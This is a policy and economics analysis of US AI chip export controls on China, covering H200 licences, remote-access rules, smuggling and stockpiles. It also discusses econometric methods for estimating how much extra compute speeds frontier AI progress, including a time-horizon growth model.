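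A licence can also have effects before any chips are delivered. If the roughly 250,000 H200s that Nvidia made before its March pause displaced Blackwell chips at IFP's upper-limit rate, American customers lost processing power equal to about 425,000 H200s. Nobody gained any processing power from the new H200s while they sat in a warehouse. Such a licence could slow the frontier slightly without helping the follower. The actual loss was probably smaller, but a formula that counts only delivered chips leaves it out.

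### What Chinese companies could use instead

The effect of delivery also depends on what the buyer could rent abroad. In October 2023, BIS ruled that advanced chips could not go to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not say whether this covered renting the chips' computing power to such an entity. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, as data centres there served Chinese customers. While Beijing was holding up H200s, Chinese companies could therefore rent better chips abroad.

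BIS moved to close this route with a rule on foreign data centres, which it released on 16 November 2026 and put into effect three days later. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that Chinese companies will have access to more computing power than about 750 H200s provide, counted across linked data centres. The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if their owner later starts renting them to Chinese companies above that threshold. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence whoever the data centre serves, with an exception for American companies. Operators who already have Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*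 (2026).

This rule probably matters more to Chinese developers than the H200 licences did. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule might cost Nvidia $44 to $62 billion of data-centre revenue over the next year. Licensed Hopper sales to China were running at less than $10 billion a year. Kress replied that Nvidia's total revenue would not suffer because other customers were waiting for the same chips. If so, the rule mostly changes who uses the chips, and some could go to frontier developers.

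Because the rule restricts renting, it also makes a future H200 licence more likely to supply chips that the buyer could not have replaced. However, comparing Chinese progress before and after mid-November could not isolate the rule's effect, because Nvidia announced its halt the day after BIS released the rule. Nvidia also reportedly asked its manufacturers to stop sending servers to four South-East Asian countries (Hindustan Times, *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*).

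### Beijing's refusal as a natural experiment

Beijing's refusal resembles a natural experiment in one respect. Chinese officials blocked H200 purchases by companies that wanted the chips and had American licences for them. A researcher could compare licensed companies that received chips in August with those that received none, and a lack of demand would not explain the difference.

The reasons for the refusal undermine much of this. Beijing wanted to rely less on American technology and to keep customers for Chinese chipmakers. It could refuse more H200s as domestic supply grew, which also made it easier for companies without H200s to get Huawei chips instead. Chinese import policy was also part of a trade dispute in which each government reacted to the other, so a change in how many H200s China let in was likely to coincide with a change in American rules.

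The exceptions Beijing made are probably a bigger problem. In July Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prefer Chinese chips for running the models. If officials allowed purchases by the companies they expected to make the best use of the chips, those companies would have improved faster anyway, and a comparison would overstate the chips' effect.

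The American allowances might have been a better source of variation. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent were each allowed 75,000 chips from Nvidia, and DiDi, a ride-hailing company, was allowed 75,000 from AMD. Tencent had been the intended buyer of 445,000 in one application. A flat ceiling cuts some companies' plans far more than others', for reasons unrelated to how fast their models were improving that year. The largest companies lose the most, so a researcher would have to adjust for size. The comparison might have been usable if the chips had arrived, but it would have measured how much chips help Chinese companies behind the frontier and provided little evidence about the frontier itself.

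### Which models could have used the chips

Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 came out too early to use the H200s. Even by July, when Moonshot launched K3, only a very small quantity had reached China.

ByteDance and Tencent received chips around the start of August. If installing them took one or two months, training a model two or three, and testing it one, the first new models to depend on those chips would appear between December 2026 and February 2027. For chips that arrived in October, the range would be February to April 2027. A company could have used the chips sooner for experiments or to train an existing model further, so products released in the autumn might have benefited somewhat.

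A cluster of 10,000 H200s is small. Running at 40% of their peak eight-bit speed for 90 days, the chips would perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. IAPS equates Colossus 2 in March to 280,000 H200s, which would do the same work in a little over three days. ByteDance and Tencent also have other chips, so the H200s would more likely speed up a project than make it possible.

Smuggling makes any such gain hard to attribute to the H200 licences. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. If that is right, a strong Chinese model in early 2027 would be weak evidence that the licences had helped.

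## What do the chip controls since 2022 show as a natural experiment?

Chinese developers have had little time to use the H200, but they have worked under American chip controls since October 2022. Researchers have used the dates of those controls to study how Chinese programmers, companies and importers responded. They find sizeable effects, but on outcomes only indirectly related to the capability of AI models. The first control also restricted much less than it was meant to.

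### What each rule changed

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it had both a data-transfer speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second between chips and a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the values it works on. The H200, for example, performs 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.

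Nvidia could therefore keep selling powerful chips to China if it slowed the links between them. Gregory Allen explains how in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Officials had expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017. They didn't realise that Nvidia could alter finished chips by blowing electrical fuses, a technique for switching off defective parts. Nvidia used the fuses to turn the A100 into the A800, and made small design changes to turn the H100 into the H800. Officials knew by December 2022 that these sales defeated the purpose of the rule, but the government took until October 2023 to block both chips.

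*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compares the best chip Nvidia could export under different rules with the B300, the most powerful chip it sold in 2025. The table pairs the paper's ratios with the best legal chip at each date.

| Date | Change | Best Nvidia chip legal for China | TPP of the B300 relative to it |
|---|---|---|---|
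| October 2022 | Limits on processing power and link speed together | A800, then H800 | 3.54 times |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits, which also cover the A800 and H800 | H20 | 23.6 times |
| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory | H20 | 23.6 times |
| April 2025 | Exporters need a licence for the H20 | Weaker chips such as the L20 | more than 23.6 times |
| July 2025 | Washington agrees to license the H20 | H20 | 23.6 times |
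| December 2025 | President Trump approves H200 sales | H200 | 3.54 times |

All the ratios use the B300 as the reference chip, so they compare the rules with one another. They don't show how far behind a Chinese buyer was at the time.

The October 2023 rule cut the processing power of the best legal chip by a factor of almost seven (23.6/3.54). The October 2022 rule hardly cut it, since the H800, which was still legal, is as fast as the H100 in the arithmetic that AI uses. But total processing performance (TPP) leaves out the speed of the links between chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power as others for the same results, and Allen interprets this as the extra computing power needed to train large models on the H800. The first rule therefore hindered Chinese companies somewhat, but a study that dates China's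 loss of access to advanced chips to October 2022 counts a year in which China could still buy them as a year without access.

The later changes are even harder to use as natural experiments. The December 2024 rule limited sales of high-bandwidth memory stacks on their own. Huawei buys or smuggles most of this memory from abroad, according to chip industry historian Chris Miller in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). But Nvidia could still sell the H20 with its memory attached. The H20 restriction of April 2025 removed the best remaining legal chip, but it lasted only about three months, probably too short for a clear effect to show in finished models.

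The timing of the controls was also related to expected progress. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* cites Miller's view that the 2022 controls came from the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress. According to *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), the tightening of late 2023 followed an announcement by SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, that it could make advanced chips. If Washington tightens its rules when it expects China to advance faster, a simple before-and-after comparison will make the controls look less effective than they are.

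### Evidence from code, companies and trade

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted forks on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in the five weeks around each of four American policy events. A fork is a copy of a project that a programmer makes in their own account. For projects related to large language models, weekly forks rose by an average of 0.143 per project in China and 0.012 in the United States, a difference of about one extra fork per project every eight weeks. Jin and colleagues also compared these projects with unrelated ones, to remove changes that affected all Chinese programming.

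They inferred each programmer's country from the time of day. They counted a fork made at hour 17 or earlier as Chinese and a later one as American, which gives China 18 hours of the day and the United States six. If the clock is set to UTC, as in GitHub's public records, the "Chinese" hours include the European working day and the American morning. A worldwide rise spread evenly over the day would look three times as large in China as in the United States. The reported rise is twelve times as large, so the uneven split of hours alone wouldn't explain it, but the two groups clearly overlap. The comparison with unrelated projects doesn't solve the problem, because interest in language models was growing worldwide.

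Two of the events raise further doubts. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 subsidises American chipmaking and isn't an export control. The last event fell in December 2024, the month DeepSeek released its V3 model, which could have led to more forks regardless of US policy. Even without these problems, forks would be a poor measure of frontier capability, because people can copy a project without building a better model from it.

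Other researchers have studied companies on the Entity List, which the US government uses to restrict sales to named companies. American exporters need a licence to sell these companies almost any controlled item, and by default the government refuses licences for sales to most of the Chinese ones. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, used data from 2012 to 2024 to compare companies on the list with companies not yet or never added to it. In the five years after a company was added, revenue was on average 58% lower than it would otherwise have been, employment 33% lower and total assets 36% lower. They found no significant effect on profit or solvency.

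Only 149 of the 1,227 listed Chinese companies had enough data. Each needed at least three years of accounts after its listing, so the sample leaves out any company that collapsed quickly, and the estimates may understate the damage. Interference between the groups could instead make the estimates overstate it. Albertson and colleagues suggest that customers may have moved to unlisted companies, and if those companies are in the comparison group, a lost sale lowers revenue in one group and raises it in the other. The listed companies in the analysis averaged about 640 employees before they were listed, so they are mostly not the giants that train leading models. A fall in revenue also need not mean a fall in technical ability.

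By contrast, Albertson and colleagues cite four studies which find that companies do more research and development (R&D) or file more patents after being added to the Entity List. They also describe work by Liu and colleagues (2024) on a 2007 American rule that restricted certain exports to China. Companies exposed to that rule raised their R&D spending by roughly 50% and patented more.

A company can lose revenue and still innovate more, but R&D intensity exaggerates the effect. It is usually R&D spending divided by revenue, so it more than doubles if revenue falls by 58% and spending stays the same. The increases in spending and patents are better evidence, although a patent for a Chinese substitute for an American component may only help a company recover what it lost. None of these outcomes measures how good an AI model is, and the 2007 rule came long before today's models.

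Trade data are a closer measure of compute. Bonnet and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tracked monthly exports of 32 semiconductor-related product categories from seven economies between January 2017 and August 2024. Their triple difference compares restricted products with unrestricted ones, China with other destinations, and the months after each rule with the months before. American chip exports to China fell by 21%. The controls had no significant effect on American exports of chipmaking equipment, but other countries' equipment exports to China rose by 66%, with increases of 139% for the European Union and 65% for Japan.

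The 21% figure doesn't measure how many AI chips China lost, because the customs categories mix AI chips with ordinary ones, and because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors in Taiwan, so those shipped directly from there to China don't count as American exports. Taiwan's chip exports to China also fell after the controls of autumn 2022. American chip exports to China had already been declining since the second half of 2021, before the main controls, while exports to the rest of the world were fairly stable. The triple difference removes changes that affect all Chinese imports or all sales of a product, but not an earlier decline specific to these chips in China.

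The growth in equipment exports could matter more in the long run, because China can use the machines to make its own chips. Some of the growth was probably stockpiling, since Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own equipment controls in 2023, which gave Chinese buyers a reason to order early.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

Comparing the models themselves would be a more direct test. Abiri (2025) reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Stanford later put the gap at 2.7%, and Epoch AI and CAISI put China's lag at seven and eight months respectively. These figures give no sign that China has fallen steadily further behind since the controls began.

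However, a constant lag in months can mean a growing gap in capability. The frontier sped up from 6 to 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a steady seven-month lag would have grown from 3.5 points to about 8. An analyst who measured the gap in points might credit the controls with widening it, although the arrival of reasoning models would be a simpler explanation.

A difference-in-differences study of the gap would need comparable scores for both countries from well before the controls took effect. Epoch AI's estimate of the Chinese lag starts in 2023, after the first rule and less than a year before the second. That leaves too little data to tell whether the two countries' scores were following parallel trends.

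The two countries also affect each other. Allen argues that the chips withheld from China went mostly to American customers, which would have sped up AI development in the United States, the comparison group. Chinese developers also learn from American models. Allen considers the evidence quite strong that DeepSeek used the outputs of OpenAI's models as training data, a practice called distillation. If American progress helps Chinese models improve, the controls could slow or speed up both countries without changing the gap between them much.

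Researchers who can't find a suitable comparison group can sometimes build one. A synthetic control is a weighted average of unaffected countries or companies that follows the affected one closely before the policy. Let Y be the affected country's score, and let A and B be the scores of two others. The researcher chooses weights w and 1 − w, with w between 0 and 1, to minimise

Σ (Y − wA − (1 − w)B)²,

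where the sum runs over the years before the policy. The same weighted average then serves as the counterfactual for the years after it. In this invented example, the policy begins after year 3:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 92 | 94 | 96 | 98 |
| Country B | 110 | 116 | 122 | 128 | 134 |
| Synthetic control (half A, half B) | 100 | 104 | 108 | 112 | 116 |
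| Affected country | 100 | 104 | 108 | 110 | 113 |
| Estimated effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −3 |

The average of A and B matches the affected country exactly for three years, though neither is much like it alone. If that match would have continued without the policy, the policy had lowered the country's outcome by three points by year 5.

Albertson and colleagues use a version of this idea to check their results. For each listed company, they repeatedly draw one comparison company at random from the same industry, favouring those with similar revenue, assets and profit before the listing. Averaged over many draws, this is the same as comparing the listed company with a weighted average of all the candidates. The weights depend on how similar the companies are, whereas a standard synthetic control chooses weights to fit past outcomes over time.

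Building a synthetic China would be much harder. A weighted average can't exceed its highest member, and few countries besides the United States have models as strong as China's, so the synthetic control would have to give American developers a large weight, even though they may have received the chips that China lost. It would also need several years of scores from before the controls. With only a handful of other countries to compare, a researcher could hardly distinguish a real effect from chance. Even if this worked, it would only estimate how far the controls held back China and wouldn't directly measure their effect on the frontier.

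### Stockpiles, leaks and ChatGPT

Companies can keep using chips they bought before a ban. Allen reports that by mid-2022 High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, had more than 10,000 A100s. According to Barath Harithas's paper for CSIS, training GPT-4, which was released in 2023, required about 25,000 chips, so High-Flyer's stock was substantial by the standards of the time.

The A800 and H800 let Chinese companies buy more chips after the first control. Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year to October 2023, although some of that came from chips rarely used for AI. DeepSeek said it trained V3 on H800s, and it released the model fourteen months after the US government banned their sale to China. The final training run took 2.79 million chip-hours. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepSeek had at least 10,000 H800s, enough to repeat that run in less than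 twelve days. A ban on new sales may therefore have little effect for a year or two and matter more as developers need larger clusters. Studies of models released in 2024 would largely miss that later effect.

Smuggling became more important once the legal chips got worse. Allen found no public evidence that anyone smuggled Nvidia chips on a large scale before October 2023, but industry sources told him that large operations were under way by early 2024. Journalists at The Information spoke to eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of sales worth more than $100 million. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that is at least about 27,000 chips in total. Huawei obtained far more chips through a shell company, which Miller reports it used to buy over two million illegally from TSMC until 2024. That year, Chinese companies legally imported about one million Nvidia chips designed for their market.

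Chinese developers could also rent chips abroad. The Institute for Progress estimates that renting and smuggling together provide more than two-fifths of China's AI compute. A study of Chinese models would therefore estimate the effect of controls that developers could partly get around, which could be much smaller than the effect of losing access to the chips.

ChatGPT's release makes the effect of the first control even harder to isolate. OpenAI launched it on 30 November 2022, less than eight weeks after the rule of 7 October. Demand for AI chips then grew in both countries, so Chinese companies had a reason to buy A800s even if they weren't worried about further controls. The launch probably didn't affect both countries equally, because American developers had a head start and could buy better chips, so a difference-in-differences comparison wouldn't remove its effect. Jin and colleagues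 mostly avoid the problem because their five-week window around the October rule ends before the launch, but a study of AI capability would need a much longer window.

October 2023 is probably the better starting date. The rule issued that month made a much larger difference to what Chinese companies could buy, and nothing as disruptive as ChatGPT followed within weeks. But the stock of H800s would still delay the effect by an unknown amount.

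### Did the controls slow China down or make it more self-reliant?

Miller thinks the controls held back Chinese chipmaking much more than Chinese models. From 2019, American pressure stopped the Chinese chipmaker SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. Without that pressure, he argues, SMIC would probably have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. The US Commerce Secretary expected Huawei to make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. But Miller found no serious slowdown in the improvement of Chinese models up to July 2025.

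Miller suggests that the chip shortage may have done more to limit how many people Chinese companies could serve. DeepSeek restricted access to its R1 model in early 2025, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand. Yet Miller also cites reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be unused. If that is roughly right, many chips are in badly run data centres or belong to companies that can't use them well. A count of China's chips would then overstate what its best developers have.

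Allen is more confident that the controls slowed Chinese models. He thinks that without them China might already be ahead of the United States. That is the right comparison, but he bases it on China's strength in patents, research papers and data-centre spending before the controls, and he doesn't estimate the effect. He has stronger evidence that DeepSeek was short of chips. Liang said in July 2024 that the company's problem was bans on chip shipments and had never been money, though he would benefit if Washington lifted the controls.

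Allen's claim about chip supply is more directly about frontier AI. If American customers got the chips withheld from China, the controls probably gave frontier developers more compute, and sales of the A800 and H800 to China took some of it away. But none of the studies of code, companies or trade tests whether those developers received the chips or made faster progress with them.

Critics give more weight to how China responded. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limited Chinese compute, but notes that more efficient methods helped DeepSeek release a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. Del Sozzo and colleagues compare the controls with Britain's failed attempt to keep textile machinery from its rivals during the Industrial Revolution. They see little evidence that a gap created by export controls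 lasts long.

The most detailed case for this view is CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell. Before the controls, Chinese companies supplied 10 to 15% of the chipmaking equipment sold in China, despite large subsidies since 2014. Their share reached 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. Shivakumar and his co-authors think the controls finally gave Chinese chipmakers a reason to buy local equipment, because they could no longer rely on foreign suppliers. This is only a before-and-after comparison, but the timing fits their explanation and the change is large.

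They also cite a projection by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese companies will supply half of the country's AI chips in 2026. This is weaker evidence, because the domestic share can rise without any growth in output if imports fall. If domestic output stays at 50 units and imports drop from 150 to 50, the domestic share rises from 25% to 50%, but the country gets half as many chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that the production capacity of Chinese companies such as Huawei was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and will fall to 2.2% in 2027. On that estimate, Chinese output could grow quickly and still fall further behind Nvidia's.

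Allen and the critics also disagree about the controls' future effects. Allen expects the controls to matter most as American developers build clusters ten or a hundred times larger, while Shivakumar and his co-authors think any American advantage may be short-lived. Kimi K3 narrowed the gap in July 2026, which seemed to support the critics. However, Moonshot reportedly trained it on rented servers in Thailand, so K3 is better evidence about access to foreign chips than about China's ability to make its own.

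## How much frontier progress does extra compute cause?

AI developers with more compute tend to have better models, partly because better models bring in more revenue and investment, much of which developers spend on chips. Economists call this reverse causation. An export licence affects the frontier mainly through the effect of chips on model quality, so researchers have to separate this from the effect of better models on chip spending.

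### When better models pay for chips

Let k be the logarithm of a developer's capability (its time horizon, say) and c the logarithm of its compute, both measured as distances from their averages. Suppose that

k = βc + u
c = δk + z.

Here β is the effect of compute on capability, and u is everything else that improves a model, such as a good research idea. The effect of capability on compute is δ, and z is everything else that changes a developer's compute, such as a fire at a supplier's factory. Solving the two equations together gives

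c = (z + δu)/(1 − βδ) and k = (βz + u)/(1 − βδ).

A good idea (a positive u) therefore raises both capability and compute. A regression of k on c divides their covariance by the variance of c. If u and z are independent and have equal variance, the result is

(β + δ)/(1 + δ²).

With β = 0.3 and δ = 0.8, the regression gives 1.1/1.64, or 0.67, which is more than twice the true effect. An analyst who relied on this estimate would predict that 10% more compute lengthens the time horizon by about 6.6%, when the true figure is 2.9%. Even if compute had no effect (β = 0), the regression would still give 0.49, and more data wouldn't correct the error.

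The numbers are invented, but spending in 2026 fits the feedback they illustrate. Amazon's cloud business, which rents out computing power, grew by 39% to $46 billion in the third quarter, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent $207 billion on capital investment in that quarter, mostly on chips and data centres, up from $113 billion a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their planned capital investment for the whole year at $720 to $740 billion.

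Current income explains only part of this. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* reports that in the first nine months of 2026 the four companies' cash from operations rose by 24%, while their capital spending rose by 93% and used up nearly all of that cash. The developers depend even more on outside funding. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but say that outside investors still provide most of the developers' budgets.

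If investors pay for chips because they expect better models, this year's compute partly reflects the capability they expect next year. Comparing each year's compute with later capability therefore doesn't rule out reverse causation.

### Looking for an outside cause

The standard remedy is an instrument, something that changes compute for reasons unrelated to how good the developer's models are. In the two equations, z is the instrument. When z rises by one unit, compute rises by 1/(1 − 0.24), or 1.32, and capability rises by 0.3/(1 − 0.24), or 0.39. Dividing the rise in capability by the rise in compute gives 0.3, the true β.

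The 0.39 is the full effect of the outside shock, including the effect of extra chips bought with revenue from better models. It is about a third larger than the direct effect of 0.3. Someone deciding on a licence would probably want the full effect, since a frontier developer that loses chips may also lose revenue and then buy fewer chips.

An instrument must change compute by a measurable amount, because otherwise the analyst divides by a number close to zero. It must also affect capability only through compute.

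Shortages of memory and packaging meet the first condition easily but the second poorly. The shortages exist largely because investors expect AI to improve, so they are worst when good ideas and large budgets are also most common. They also affect every developer at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. A fault that delayed one company's chips would allow a better comparison, because some developers rely on Nvidia and others on Google, but such events are rare.

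Delays in connecting data centres to the electricity grid are more promising. They depend on local utilities and permits, and they affect one site at a time. Similarly, Microsoft cut its planned annual spending by $5 billion (about 3%) in October 2026 because other companies were late in delivering capacity, according to Fitzgerald. But developers choose their sites, and a company in a hurry will pay more for one with power available, so the delays may fall mostly on less important projects. A delayed developer can also rent capacity elsewhere.

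Cryptocurrency miners buy graphics chips for reasons unrelated to AI research, which makes mining a possible instrument for frontier compute, but they mostly want cheaper chips than frontier developers do. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) tracked rental prices on the marketplace Vast.ai after mining software for a new cryptocurrency, Pearl, became available. Rents rose by about 38% for budget graphics cards and about 15% for data-centre chips such as the H100. The paper attributes the 15% to general AI demand and subtracts it from the 38%, leaving 23 percentage points as the effect of mining. This method assumes that mining barely affected rents for data-centre chips. If that is right, mining can't serve as an instrument for frontier compute.

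Earlier cryptocurrency mining booms were also small by today's standards. Nvidia had sold separate cards for miners since 2017, and it reported about $550 million of cryptocurrency revenue over its 2022 financial year, according to *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025). The true figure may be higher, because the United States penalised Nvidia for obscuring such revenue. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in a single quarter of 2026 was almost 200 times that reported figure.

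*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses local wages as an instrument to study the related question of how AI companies choose between researchers and compute. Wages would not work as an instrument for β, because a company that pays less for researchers can hire more of them and improve its models without any extra chips.

### What comparisons across models find

Without an instrument, the simplest approach is to compare many models and adjust for as many other differences between them as possible. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) does this for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It relates each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, adjusting for release period and developer. It concludes that compute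 accounts for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier.

Mertens and colleagues measure improvement in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. The score rose from 30.2% for Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of their data, to 84.6% for GPT-4.5, the best in the last part, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Training compute rose about 5,000-fold between the two models, or about 3.7 tenfold increases. Each tenfold increase adds an estimated 0.79, so compute alone would add 0.79 × 3.7 = 2.9, more than the whole improvement.

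That 0.79 comes from a sample in which most models are small. When Mertens and colleagues used only the larger models of major developers, the estimate fell to 0.47. At that rate compute would add 1.7, or about 70% of the improvement, so its share depends heavily on which models are used to estimate the slope. The compute figures for large closed models are also estimates by outsiders, although compute remained the main driver when they left those models out. Their study excluded reasoning models, which have set the frontier since late 2024.

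Reverse causation applies to all of this evidence, and in comparisons between developers it could bias the estimate in either direction. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, notes that developers choose how much to scale up after seeing how good their algorithms are, perhaps in small experiments. Developers with the best algorithms may also have the most resources, which would make the effect of compute look too large. But a developer whose algorithms are good enough to lead has less need to scale, which would make the effect look too small. This second case corresponds to a negative δ in the two equations. With δ = −0.2, the regression gives 0.1/1.04, or about 0.10, a third of the true effect.

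Whitfill found tentative evidence that the error can be large. Experiments that kept algorithms fixed estimated the exponent relating a model's error to the amount of training data at about 0.37. A 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, which used data on historical models, estimated it at about 0.04. If selection explains the whole difference, the historical data understate the return to scaling by a factor of nine and overstate algorithmic progress by the same factor. Whitfill calls this a first-pass calculation, because the two kinds of study differ in many other ways. In his simulations, a true rate of algorithmic progress of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% when better algorithms were used with more data, and as 93% when they were used with less.

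### From compute growth to longer time horizons

A structural model avoids the regression by specifying how compute produces capability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built one for the time horizon in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Their model implies that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

Let H be the time horizon, T the compute used to train the model, and E the compute used for research experiments. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, so that doubling A has the same effect as doubling T. The horizon then depends on the product of the two:

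H = F(A·T).

Write g for a growth rate, with a subscript for the quantity that is growing. If a 1% rise in A·T lengthens the horizon by γ%, then

g_H = γ(g_A + g_T).

The next step explains where better algorithms come from. Whitfill and colleagues borrow an equation that economists use for the production of ideas. In it, progress depends on experimental compute and on how much researchers have already discovered:

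dA/dt = m·A^(1−b)·E^λ, which means g_A = m·E^λ/A^b.

Here m is a constant, λ measures how much experiments help, and b measures how much harder new ideas become to find. For g_A to be steady, E^λ and A^b must grow at the same rate, so λ·g_E = b·g_A. Algorithms therefore improve at the rate

g_A = (λ/b)·g_E.

Compute now enters twice, once through training and once through experiments. If a developer increases both at the same rate g, substitution gives

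g_H = γ(1 + λ/b)·g.

This model allows γ to change as AI systems improve. But the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which is possible in the model only if γ stayed constant over that period. If γ remains constant, halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of the time horizon, increasing its doubling time from seven months to fourteen.

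The two steady trends can't establish causation by themselves, because any two quantities that grow steadily have a constant ratio of growth rates. The number of AI papers might have fitted just as well. The causal claim comes from the assumed equations, so its reliability depends on how accurate they are.

Whitfill and colleagues used two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to test whether γ is constant. Each developer trained models of several sizes in nearly the same way, so differences in compute within a family don't reflect differences in algorithms. Comparing models within a family also removes most of the reverse causation, since the success of the smaller models didn't fund the larger ones. They estimated most models' time horizons from benchmark scores and measured those of the Llama models directly, though less carefully than is usual.

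If γ is constant, a plot of log horizon against log compute should be a straight line with slope γ in every model family. A single slope explained 90.6% of the variation within families and benchmarks, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The line flattened at the highest compute levels, perhaps because Llama's developer trained models of every size on the same amount of text. Adjusting for this raised the share explained to 94.9%. The estimated γ is about 0.45, so doubling training compute with the same algorithms multiplies the horizon by about 1.4 (2^0.45).

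That is fairly good support for the link between training compute and the horizon, but it comes from only two model families, neither at the frontier. It doesn't test the equation for algorithmic progress. For that equation, Whitfill and colleagues cite a separate estimate that λ/b is about 0.95 for OpenAI. Combined with the value of γ, this gives γ(1 + λ/b) = 0.89. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the horizon should then double about every 190 days. Kwa and colleagues measured 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The agreement is encouraging, but some of it may be luck, because the estimate of λ/b comes from a model that also includes human researchers.

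### What a slowdown would cost, and what the model leaves out

Whitfill and colleagues applied the result to OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. The horizon at a 50% success rate would then reach one month of human work in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. At an 80% success rate, it would reach one month seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones would be delayed more because more of the progress towards them would happen during the slowdown.

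These delays get longer if the flattening in the test data is real. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute rises, the model fitted the two families slightly better, and the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% success grew from two years to seven. The length of the delay therefore depends as much on a small bend in the line, which 30 data points can barely show, as on the slowdown.

The most important assumption is that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute and not on the amount of research labour. As Whitfill and colleagues state, this rules out a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster without any growth in compute. They also tried a version that adds human researchers, whose numbers keep growing at their usual pace, but no AI researchers. In that version, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead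 of 50%.

Cunningham and colleagues model the excluded case, in which AI progress speeds up AI research. They estimate that this progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think it is rising. If it reaches 15%, the pace of the frontier would no longer depend on compute growth in the way the proportional model assumes, and losing some chips might delay the leader by much more or much less than we would predict from past data.

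### What ten per cent more compute is worth

An export licence is more likely to change the amount of compute a developer has than its long-run growth rate. Suppose that a developer's compute grows fivefold a year, and that it permanently gets 10% more than it would have had. In the proportional model, its log horizon eventually rises by γ(1 + λ/b) × ln 1.1. In a normal year it rises by γ(1 + λ/b) × ln 5. Dividing one by the other gives

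ln 1.1/ln 5 = 0.059 years,

or about three weeks. The uncertain factor γ(1 + λ/b) cancels, so the answer depends only on how fast compute grows. There is also a simple way to see it. A developer with 10% more compute today has what it would otherwise have had in three weeks' time.

This counts the full benefit, including the better algorithms that eventually come from running more experiments. Estimates that hold algorithms fixed give a smaller and more immediate effect. Ho and colleagues compared models within three Llama families and found that each unit of log compute adds 0.168 to their capability score. The frontier rose by 0.55 a year on the same scale. Since 10% more compute raises log compute by 0.095, it is worth 0.168 × 0.095/0.55 of a year, or about 11 days. Cunningham and colleagues use a higher value of about 6.5 ECI points for each unit of log compute, or 4.5 points per doubling,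 which is close to the 4 points assumed in the earlier invented examples. At the current pace of 14 points a year, 10% more compute is then worth about 16 days.

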